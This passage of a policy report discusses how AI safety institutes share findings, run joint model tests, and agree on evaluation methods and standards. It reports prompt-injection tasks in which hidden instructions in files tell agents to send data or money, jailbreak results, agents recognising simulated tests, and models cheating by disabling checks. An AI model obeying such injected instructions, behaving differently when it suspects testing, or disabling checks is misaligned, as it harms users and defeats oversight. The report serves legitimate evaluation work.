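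*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* suggests a barrier within the AI Office between the staff who act as a safety institute and those who enforce the law. It also cites the EU's cartel rules, under which a company that reports an illegal price-fixing arrangement can avoid or reduce its fine. The barrier would need exceptions. For example, if British testers warned the safety staff that a model on sale in Europe could help someone build a weapon, the enforcement staff would need to know.

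For now, the AI Office tries to reassure developers by starting with "technical compliance dialogues", though it may use its formal powers if these fail, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, wants to combine British technical expertise with European enforcement, so that public authorities oversee decisions about models like Mythos. This would make the UK institute's findings more useful, but it would also give developers a reason to withhold information, which they don't have now.

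### Secret reports and the Five Eyes

Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. The alliance's members already have security-cleared staff, secure networks and common rules for handling secrets, so the two countries' institutes would not have to build a secure system of their own first. If the UK institute discovered that a model could disable the control systems of power stations, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could send the details to its Canadian counterpart, which could brief cleared officials at the Canadian institute.

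The five countries' cyber security agencies already work together on AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*, the agencies' joint call for action from June 2026, describes their partnership as "deep and transparent" and their sharing of threat information as critical to collective security.

Six of the Network's ten members, including Japan and the EU, are outside this system, though a power station in Japan might be just as vulnerable as one in Canada. New Zealand could receive the report on power stations through the alliance, although it is not a Network member. Britain can share secrets with some of the six under separate agreements, but it would have to decide on each recipient.

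Using intelligence channels can also make a finding harder to share later. Intelligence partners normally need the supplying government's permission before passing on a secret. If the British report drew on American intelligence, the UK institute might need US consent to give the Network even a summary.

### How securities regulators shared information

Regulators of financial markets had a similar problem. A fraudster could trade shares in one country and keep the profits in another, and not all regulators could demand bank records. Some countries built networks of two-way memorandums, but these proved cumbersome, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 years of facilitating cross border enforcement cooperation*. In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) created a single memorandum for all its members. Like most agreements between AI safety institutes,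 it isn't legally binding.

IOSCO's *MoU FAQs* says that before a regulator can sign the MoU, it must answer nine questions and attach the laws that support its answers. It must show, for example, that it can obtain trading and bank records, send them abroad and keep the information it receives from foreign regulators confidential. Specialists from other regulators check the answers, a screening group makes a recommendation, and the chairs of three IOSCO bodies decide.

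Applicants that lack a necessary power can join a separate list of regulators committed to obtaining it. They learn exactly which law blocks them, which helps them ask their governments to change it. If a signatory later becomes unwilling or unable to help, the others can raise the matter, and the three chairs can end its participation.

The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year, fewer than the Network has members. It had 131 by February 2026, according to IOSCO (2026). Exchanges of information rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021.

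Several of the first 24 signatories had to ask their governments for new legal authority to share information, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO strengthens international cooperation to fight illegal securities*. A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO’s Fight* reports that South Korea and Uruguay moved from the waiting list to full status after changing their legal systems. IOSCO also pressured members that had not signed. CMS's *IOSCO* (2013) describes a resolution to gradually reduce those members' influence over key decisions, and full membership now requires a signature.

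In 2017 IOSCO added an enhanced memorandum for regulators with stronger powers. Its signatories can obtain telephone and internet records for one another and compel people to attend interviews, according to SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*. Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU* (2025) reported that thirty regulators, including Kenya's, had signed it by May 2025. Regulators with unequal powers could therefore cooperate on common minimum terms, while those with stronger powers went further.

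AI safety institutes could borrow the questions IOSCO asks applicants about secrecy laws and confidentiality. But nearly all the institutes would fail its questions about powers, because they cannot compel developers to cooperate. IOSCO accepts applicants that get information through another part of their government, but Britain has no other body that can force a developer to submit an unreleased model for testing.

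Securities regulators exchange records to catch and punish offenders, and the firms involved have little say. AI developers cooperate with most institutes partly because they do not expect punishment. If a memorandum allowed every finding to be used for enforcement, developers might cooperate less, leaving the institutes with fewer findings to exchange.

Financial regulators also have more reason than AI institutes to return favours. Money moves through many countries, so a regulator that refuses a request may soon need help itself. Most leading AI developers are American, so the US centre has more to give than to receive, and the US government regards their technology as a strategic advantage. Leaks from AI institutes are more dangerous, because a stolen method for defeating a model's safeguards could help attackers anywhere until the developer fixed the weakness, whereas a stolen bank record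 mainly harms the people named in it.

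## What happened when institutes tested models together

The Network's members avoided most of these secrecy problems in their joint tests. They completed three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, mostly on models whose weights anyone could download. Their main aim was to learn how to test models together.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Safeguards in different languages; hacking skills | AI agents: leaks, fraud and hacking skills |
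| Leads | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); United Kingdom (cyber security) | Singapore (leaks and fraud); United Kingdom (cyber security) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four main models, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one test | 10, in the language strand | 9, in the leaks and fraud strand |
| Who ran models | The three leads | Singapore, United Kingdom, Japan, Australia | Singapore, United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia, France, South Korea |
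| American part | Joint lead | Comments and analysis on cyber security | None |

### Three scores for one model

In October and November 2024, technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes met every week to test Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. One had school maths problems, one had reading questions that sometimes had no answer, and one had questions in fourteen languages. The staff wanted to see how their methods compared. They expected to learn little about Llama, because models already scored close to the maximum in maths and reading.

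At first, Singapore scored the model at 89.9% on the maths problems, the United Kingdom at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes had used the same eight examples. When staff exchanged code and the model's full answers, they found that their software extracted the final answer in different ways and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they corrected the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

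The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for the reading questions. The same model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the US centre's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the United Kingdom's. The US staff had worked hardest on their prompts, adding detailed instructions and asking for step-by-step reasoning. But only Singapore gave the model examples, four in all, so the scores cannot show how much each choice mattered. A nine-point gap could easily reverse a ranking of two similar models.

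The US centre ran the language test alone. Llama did better in English than in any other language, and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the American staff had written all the worked examples in English, which may have made the other languages harder for the model. Members concluded that native speakers could help design fairer tests.

### Ten languages in February 2025

For the next exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They used the prompts to try to make Mistral Large and Gemma 2 help with crimes, reveal private information, violate copyright or ignore their instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. Another model evaluated every answer,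 and speakers of each language then checked the evaluations.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's as safe and relevant. Safeguards generally worked slightly better in English, but both models stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English results in every language. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, reviewers accepted only about half of at least one model's answers to these prompts. On privacy, however, the best other language scored about 8 points higher than English for one model and 14 points higher for the other.

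The automated judge was less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Kiswahili, the rate was no higher than 5%. They disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. For example, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needed and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer because of the warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

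Translation caused problems that no automated judge could have solved. The Canadian institute wrote its Cantonese prompts in the Hong Kong dialect but assessed the answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt concerned the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. It had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping someone copy the poem there was no longer a violation.

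The UK institute led a separate strand on cyber security. It gave Mistral Large 40 hacking puzzles from the public benchmark Cybench and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated material so members could see whether the model's skills changed with the language. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members agreed on the prompting method at the start and used the British software Inspect throughout. This saved them much of the time they had spent reconciling results in the pilot. The summary gives lessons from this strand but no scores.

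### Agents that leak, defraud and obey hidden instructions

The July 2025 exercise was the Network's largest. It tested AI agents, which are models that plan a series of steps and use software tools to carry out a task. An agent can do harm before it gives its final answer, so evaluators have to examine every step it took.

Every Network member except the United States took part. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. That strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The agents' tools were simulated, so they could appear to send an email or move money without affecting anyone.

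In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the user made an innocent request, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The remaining requests were innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting several tweets from a file when one of them contained a password.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the criteria for passing depended on the situation. The agent passed a harmful task by refusing it outright, a task with a hidden instruction by ignoring or rejecting that instruction, and a risky task by completing it safely or asking the user for clarification. It failed if it refused an innocent request altogether.

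Two models acted as agents and two others as judges. Speakers of each language also assessed the agents' work.

| Model | Role | Range across languages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, weights not public) | Agent | Passed 33–57% of tasks | 46% |
| B (smaller, weights public) | Agent | Passed 14–35% of tasks | 23% |
| C (large, weights not public) | Judge | Disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks | 23% |
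| D (smaller, weights public) | Judge | Disagreed with people on 23–41% of tasks | 28% |

The averages for the judges come from UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results.

The agents did badly, sometimes because they were incapable rather than dangerous. In English, they failed about 30% of the harmless tasks, often because they could not use the tools properly, so a pass rate of 46% does not mean that the agent caused harm in the other 54% of cases. The best results for any model and type of risk were about 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the February exercise. Agents may well be harder to make safe than chatbots, but the two exercises used different models and tasks, and the February exercise did not depend on tools.

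No language was consistently the safest. Model A passed 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi, while Model B passed 24% in English and 35% in French. With only 156 tasks per language, chance could produce differences of around ten points. Model A's lead over Model B is more reliable, since it held in all nine languages.

The Farsi results show how a safety score can mislead. Model B scored 8 points higher on the sensitive-information tasks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian evaluators examined its behavior and concluded that it scored higher because it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. Both agents also tended to complete harmful tasks in English but only partly complete them in Farsi. The evaluators expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

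Some agents also noticed that the test was artificial. One created a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, then warned that people should use such simulations responsibly. The evaluators counted at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B in the English tests. An agent that recognises a simulation might behave differently with a real customer.

### Judging the judges

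The automated judges disagreed with people most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were too lenient in most languages, though in Mandarin both judges were stricter than the human evaluators. They sometimes misread the task. In one case the user wanted to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as innocent. In others an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had begun the task, but some of the judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

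Disagreement also depended on the kind of task. In Farsi, Model C's judgments differed from people's on only 4% of the tasks with a hidden instruction, but on 43.5% of the innocent tasks that were easy to handle badly. A judge's average disagreement rate hides this difference. An agent's overall pass rate similarly doesn't show whether the agent failed by obeying a criminal or by being unable to open a file.

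The human evaluators also disagreed with each other about whether an agent could safely send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some preferred to pass or fail every task, while others often marked unclear cases as impossible to assess. When a judge and a person disagree on such a task, the judge is not necessarily wrong.

The French and South Korean institutes also tried variations on the tests. The French institute simplified the judge's prompt by no longer asking it to identify the type of task, which the evaluators already knew. The South Korean institute varied Model A's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models usually passed more tasks than smaller versions of the same model, but one large model did worse than its smaller version in the fraud tests. The institute could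 not tell whether the larger model was better at carrying out fraud or the judge had made mistakes.

### The hacking tests

The UK institute led the cyber security strand. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the EU AI Office, the United Kingdom and Australia ran these tests. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the records of what the agents did.

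The testers gave two more models, E and F, the 40 Cybench puzzles and 79 easier ones from a benchmark called Intercode. In each puzzle, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, often by exploiting a security flaw. With the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles and 10.5% of the Cybench puzzles. Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Scores differed far more between benchmarks than between models.

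The institutes then changed one setting at a time. Doubling each agent's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes. Running more than five attempts at each puzzle did little to reduce uncertainty. When the testers removed the tool for running Python, a programming language, the agents found another way to run it but used far more tokens.

The two models also failed in different ways. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts. Model E rarely gave up, but in 55% of its attempts it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. A score alone would not show this difference, which matters to developers trying to improve an agent and to institutes estimating what a better-designed agent could do.

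Some failures were the testers' own fault. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for typical error messages found signs of faulty equipment or missing files in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. A more capable agent could probably have found another way to solve these puzzles, but the reported scores may still be too low.

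The report also contradicts itself on temperature. In the detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues, Model E got worse at high temperatures and Model F barely changed. Their closing recommendations swap the two models, and the British summary repeats the swap. The detailed analysis is probably correct because it includes the measurements. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. The recommendation to tune the temperature separately for each model holds either way.

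### What the institutes learned about method

The pilot is the best argument for testing together. If Singapore had tested Llama alone, it could have published 89.9% without knowing that its software was partly responsible for the low score. Other researchers already knew that prompts and settings affect results, but the institutes found this particular error because they compared code. They later used several lessons from the pilot in the Network's guidance on testing.

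Members also learned to settle more in advance. By July 2025 they were using two judges instead of one and hiding the judges' verdicts from the human evaluators, because the verdicts might have influenced them. They still needed to agree earlier on ambiguous tasks and to report each type of task separately. Translating the agents' tools was especially difficult. If a translator changed a customer's name in the task but not in the matching database, the agent could fail because it had no way to find the customer.

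Singapore ran nearly all the tests in a strand on its own platform. This removed many of the differences that had caused problems in the pilot, but it also gave the other members less chance to find an error in that platform. The repeat tests by Australia and Japan in February 2025 were a sensible compromise. They covered only two languages but provided an independent check.

### Why the results could not decide a release

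*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the purpose of the July exercise was improving methods, "not ranking models". The February summary warned readers not to use its results to judge whether a model was suitable for release. In the full reports, the evaluators identified the models only by letter, so even readers who know that Mistral Large and Gemma 2 took part in February cannot tell which did better.

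The design also meant that the tests could not show whether the agents were safe. Singapore based its main results on a single run in each language and gave its agents few protections, because it wanted to expose basic weaknesses. A company selling an agent could add filters that block many harmful actions. Most of the tests were also public, so some of the answers might have been in a model's training data. The US centre and Scale AI, an American data company, were more careful about this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Scale kept the test data private, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

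To support a release decision, institutes would need the version the developer plans to sell, its real safeguards, private test questions, an agreed limit on acceptable risk, and someone with the authority to act on the result. The Network had none of these. The anonymous results probably made it easier for a regulator like the EU AI Office to take part without appearing to judge a company.

### Who ran the models

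In November 2026 researchers at the University of Oxford and two other organisations published *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who did what in the three exercises. They distinguish authority over the design of a test from control of the computers and models needed to run it. They compiled 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise, leaving out the United States in July 2025.

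| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The institutes that led an exercise, or a strand of one, also ran models in it. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs. Kenya's role grew between February and July 2025, when it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran these tasks and supplied the scoring method. Australia, France and South Korea also contributed to the design of the July exercise and ran models in it.

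Adan and colleagues argue that an institute can take part in an evaluation without gaining the ability to conduct one. To repeat its fraud tasks on a new model, the Kenyan institute would need computing power, access to the model and perhaps Singapore's help. The published records do not show that it has the computing power or the access. Canada's institute is in a similar position, which suggests that national wealth is not the whole explanation. Its staff translated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, and may have preferred to concentrate on languages.

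The study cannot settle this, because public documents do not show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it. An institute might also have run tests that nobody mentioned. The pilot report names only its three leads, so seven of the 29 records contain no role and all the evidence comes from the other 22. Public accounts also disagree on who led the July exercise. The Australian page lists Japan as a lead, but Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the United Kingdom.

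Adan and colleagues also note that the automated judges performed worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages whose speakers had little control over the exercise. India is not a Network member, and Kenya did not run the tests. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this lack of control caused the errors, and other evidence makes a link doubtful. In July Singapore itself analysed the Hindi results. In February the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan helped lead that exercise and ran its own tests. The judge's error rate in Kiswahili that month was at most 5%. A shortage of training data could explain the poor results in Telugu and Kiswahili, but it is a less convincing explanation for Japanese.

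### How far the United States took part

The United States had a smaller role in each successive exercise. It helped lead the pilot in November 2024, and according to Korea AISI it was then one of four countries leading the Network's testing work, with the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan.

In the February 2025 exercise, the US centre most likely contributed only to the cyber security strand, and only to its analysis. The Network's summary credits the United States with comments and analysis on cyber security. Vij and colleagues and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) do not list it as a participant, but both describe the tests of safeguards in different languages, not the cyber security tests.

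The United States did not take part in the July exercise, and the full report does not list it among the nine participants. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten participating countries, but that may be a count of the Network's members. The testers did use the US centre's publicly available software to run Cybench.

The Network's reports do not explain the American absence. It came after a change of administration and a month after the centre was renamed, so the centre's staff may have had new instructions or little time. The centre had not left the Network. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, an American representative attended the July meeting in Vancouver, where the results came out. Kenya had contributed tasks to the exercise but was not listed among the countries at the meeting.

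*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that the American withdrawal from joint testing has made the Network's coordination "increasingly nominal". American participation has declined, but the other nine members completed their largest exercise without the United States. The US centre then hosted the Network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025. NIST, the centre's parent agency, wrote that the preliminary consensus reached there reflected many of the centre's own efforts, including its draft guidelines for automated tests. NIST had a reason to emphasise this influence, but the centre was still coordinating with its partners by hosting the meeting and helping to write guidance.

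The later record of joint testing supports Rost's claim more strongly. The Network published three exercises in eight months, but Adan and colleagues found no more in the following fifteen months, up to October 2026. The members may have been concentrating on guidance or testing in private. If they have stopped testing together, the absence of the United States is probably not the only cause, because the other nine had already shown that they could manage without it.

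### British and American tests of unreleased models

Outside the Network, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the models were released in late 2024. Both developers gave the institutes early access. The institutes examined the models' abilities in biology, cyber security and software development, and published their findings in November and December.

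On 40 public hacking challenges, the American testers found that o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they had tried. Both institutes also found that they could usually get round the safeguards of the version of Claude they tested. These results were more useful for a release decision than the Network's, because they concerned named products that the developers could still change. But the institutes had limited time for the tests.

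No later joint report of this kind appears to exist. British and American testers both examined some later models, such as Anthropic's Fable 5, but it is unclear whether they planned that work together or compared their results. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked that American agencies test new models first, which would have made a joint test before release very difficult.

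## Agreeing on test methods, standards and recognition of results

If a model solves a hacking task on 20% of single attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. One institute could therefore report 20% and another 89% for the same model, and both would be right. An institute that required at least six successes in ten attempts would report less than 1%.

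The 89% figure is more useful to a criminal who can keep trying, and the 20% figure to a company that needs an agent to get a job right the first time. Readers cannot always convert one figure into the other, because the formula assumes the same chance of success on every attempt. For example, a model could average 20% over a hundred tasks by always solving twenty of them and never solving the other eighty. Ten attempts at each task would then still give 20%.

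Institutes can avoid such confusion by agreeing on a test method. A standards body can turn that method into a formal standard. Governments can also agree to accept one another's test results without repeating the tests, an arrangement called mutual recognition. Different organisations control each step.

| Step | What it produces | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared method | Voluntary guidance on designing, running and reporting tests | The institutes |
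| Formal standard | A document that a recognised standards body approves by consensus | National standards bodies, voting in international or European organisations |
| Mutual recognition | An agreement to accept another country's results | Governments, and regulators where a result has legal effect |

Governments could skip the formal standard and recognise results directly, but they would then have to settle among themselves what a result means.

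### What the Network has agreed

The Network's members agreed on eight points, which UK AISI published in February 2026. They said evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, explain their methods, and measure either a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, depending on the purpose. Evaluators should check the quality of their results even with few resources, for example by reading records of what the model did. They should report each evaluation separately, including the elicitation, and state the main findings in terms non-specialists can understand. They should also estimate uncertainty, make test conditions realistic, and consider different languages and cultures.

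An institute could follow all eight points and report either 20% or 89%, as long as it explained its choice.

The guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July is more specific. It separates how testers obtain a model's answers from how they grade them. Models in a comparison should always be graded the same way, but prompts and settings may differ, because a prompt that suits one model can fail with another and reveal little about what the second model can do.

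The guidance also tells testers not to report results on the same questions they used to improve their prompts. It suggests using a few questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. An institute with a hundred programs, each containing a security flaw, might use 4, 72 and 24. If the model found 11 of the last 24 flaws, its score would be 46%, but its true success rate on similar programs could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 65%. Splitting the questions this way helps prevent inflated scores but makes a small test much less precise. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and an institute with thousands of questions could use a smaller share for tuning.

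Testers should also record the model's version, its settings, whether its safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran it. Companies sometimes run a compressed or faulty version of the same model, which can lower its score. Models can raise their scores by cheating, for example by finding the answers online or disabling a check they would otherwise fail.

The guidance warns that the way testers combine results from repeated attempts changes what the test measures. It says testers should choose a method that fits their purpose and document it, but it doesn't set the number of attempts. Two institutes following the guidance could still publish results of 20% and 89%, though a careful reader could now see why they differ.

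The document mainly covers existing, computer-graded tests of capability. It does not cover tests of safeguards or agents, or studies of whether a model helps people do more than they could with an internet search. These are some of the most important tests for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The guidance also leaves out how to interpret results, so the members have agreed on how to produce a score but not on what score should worry a government. This was a sensible starting point for ten institutes with different mandates, but it gives them little to recognise beyond each other's scores.

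In February the members had also listed five open questions: what information to share, what evaluators with limited resources should test first, how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it, how flexible report templates should be, and whether every evaluation needs a risk model (an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm).

According to UK AISI, the French institute's July paper advises evaluators to start with the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. They can run light tests first and go deeper only if these show something. The Singaporean institute's paper recommends using realistic test environments and measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it. None of the July papers covered risk models or templates. Templates matter because an official who relies on a foreign report needs to find the number of attempts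 and the state of the safeguards.

### The American draft behind the guidance

The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US centre released on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network published its points of agreement. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft draws on the centre's experience of testing frontier models with leading American AI organisations. It is voluntary and covers choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The public could comment until 31 March.

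The Network took three design principles from the American draft: tests should allow comparison, resemble real use and keep costs under control. It also repeatedly refers readers to the draft for more detail. The United States therefore shaped the Network's method, although it had taken no part in the joint tests of July 2025. The method also draws on the UK institute for its three-way split of questions and on Singapore for much of its practical advice on costs and grading.

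In July the Network still cited NIST's January draft. If NIST's final version is substantially different, the members will have to revise their guidance or accept that it no longer matches NIST's.

NIST has since worked on both comparability and flexibility, which can conflict. Its statistical report NIST AI 800-3 analyses 22 models on three benchmarks and shows how evaluators can estimate a model's accuracy and uncertainty more efficiently by accounting for the difficulty of each question. Other institutes could apply this method to their own results. But ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a newer draft that helps organisations build their own assessments instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests". A hospital choosing software would probably benefit from a tailored test, but two hospitals in different countries could both follow the framework and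 produce results that can't be compared.

### Who votes on formal standards

NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) explains that a government agency can publish guidelines on its own authority, but a formal standard needs consensus and the approval of a recognised body. The main international forum for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) counted 39 participating members and 26 observers, with 31 standards published and 35 more in development.

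Each country has one member at ISO, usually its national standards body and never its AI safety institute. The American, British and German members are private organisations, while the Japanese, South Korean and Chinese members are government bodies. To influence a standard, an institute must advise its national body or have one of its experts nominated to a working group. Experts in these groups are supposed to consider technical merit, not national interests.

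This affects how easily a government can coordinate its own position. Japan's economy ministry oversees both the agency that houses the Japanese institute and the committee that represents Japan at ISO. The British government moved its institute to the Cabinet Office in a day, but it cannot simply order the British Standards Institution to vote for the institute's methods.

A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count. Suppose 30 participating members vote, and nobody else does. A result of 22 to 8 fails despite 73% support, because eight is more than a quarter of 30. If the Network's nine national members were all among those 30 and voted together, they could block the draft, but they would need at least 14 other countries to pass it.

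The EU has no vote at ISO, though its member states do. For the AI Act, it relies mainly on the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. When a company follows a European standard that the Commission has accepted for this purpose, the law presumes that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), a standard that is vague about which legal provision each part satisfies weakens this presumption and raises the risk of litigation. Phrases such as "where appropriate" helped the Network's members agree on their mission, but similar wording in a European standard could leave a company unsure whether it had obeyed the law.

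Formal standards are also slow. Fort notes that committees typically revise them every five years, though they can start earlier. To speed up the process, NIST is writing "zero drafts", complete first versions of standards, including one on AI testing. It improves these drafts with public comments and says it will then submit them to the standards process led by the private sector, where other participants can change or reject them.

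Some subjects may not be ready for a standard. NIST considers standards for testing methods urgent and feasible, but thinks test datasets and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard) need more scientific work first. Mutual recognition depends heavily on conformity assessment.

### Three models from 2024

Fort proposed three ways for institutes to take part in setting standards and rated each for speed, legitimacy and expertise. A small group with similar views can move quickly, but excluded countries may reject its work.

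| Who sets the standard | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the countries that signed in Seoul | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The existing ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (studying how a model works inside) |

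The Network has partly followed the first model. It agreed on methods within five months of publishing its points of agreement, much faster than a formal committee normally could. But it has not set safety thresholds, which Fort considered a good subject for such a group. Fort also expected most institutes to need broader mandates and more staff before they could set standards, and suggested they later submit their work to SC 42. The Network's July announcement mentions coordination with standards bodies but no plan to submit the guidance.

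The second model has produced little at government level. NIST presents leadership in standards partly as a way to combat adversaries' growing influence, which leaves little room for writing them with China. Experts have found more common ground. In November 2026, a group led by Zeng Yi in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in Cambridge published the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It notes that different tests of the same AI model can lead to different conclusions, and recommends exchanging methods and testing jointly before exploring mutual recognition. The Network has been following much the same order. The report expresses its writers' views and does not commit any government.

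The third model was already operating in 2024, and it has advanced furthest. By March 2026 NIST was contributing to SC 42's series on AI testing, which includes two parts on attacking models to find weaknesses. It was also working on a standard for schemes that assess AI products and editing another on the format of incident reports. Although the US centre is part of NIST, a standards agency, it does not lead this work. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory coordinates the US government's work on AI standards.

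### Domestic organisation and influence abroad

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argued in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that a country's influence over international standards depends partly on how it organises standard-setting at home. European countries typically have one central national body, which also represents the country at ISO and IEC. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the country at ISO, has limited authority over them.

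The difference matters most when ISO takes up a new subject. A German manufacturer is likely to hear about it early through the German standards body and can help write the first draft. An American competitor may be working in a domestic organisation that has no seat at ISO. If it joins late, it may have to redesign its products to meet a standard that others wrote.

Büthe and Mattli surveyed firms in the United States and several European countries. European firms reported learning about proposed standards earlier and influencing them more successfully than American firms did. Economic power alone does not easily explain this, since the United States had the largest national market. But the firms were judging their own influence, and because the comparison covers few countries, other differences between America and Europe may also have contributed.

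Parts of this account fit AI. NIST describes government agencies as one group of stakeholders among many in the American system. It also reports that people involved in AI standards want them written sooner and with more varied expertise, and it is trying to meet both demands with its zero drafts. If these drafts work, American participants will more often bring a prepared text to ISO, which is the advantage Büthe and Mattli found in Europe.

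Other factors in AI favour the United States. The leading American developers have information about their models that European standards bodies can get only from them. ANSI also runs the secretariat of SC 42. NIST influenced the Network's guidance without an ISO vote because it had a detailed draft ready. This is consistent with the idea that early drafting brings influence, but it had little to do with how the United States organises formal standards.

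The AI Act gives companies a legal reason to follow European standards, an advantage for Europe that Büthe and Mattli's account does not depend on. If those standards spread abroad, the size of the EU market and the threat of fines could explain it just as well as the structure of European standards bodies could. The theory therefore probably applies to votes in SC 42, but much less to the tests institutes use. A new survey asking AI developers when they learned of draft standards, and whether they changed those drafts, would provide better evidence.

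### What recognition would save

Under mutual recognition, institutes would accept one another's evaluations. *Safer together*, an article based on a report by the think tank The Future Society, argues that this would avoid redundant tests, save resources and reduce costs for developers, but it doesn't estimate the savings. If ten institutes each needed ten days of a developer's help to test a model, full recognition would cut the developer's total from 100 days to 10.

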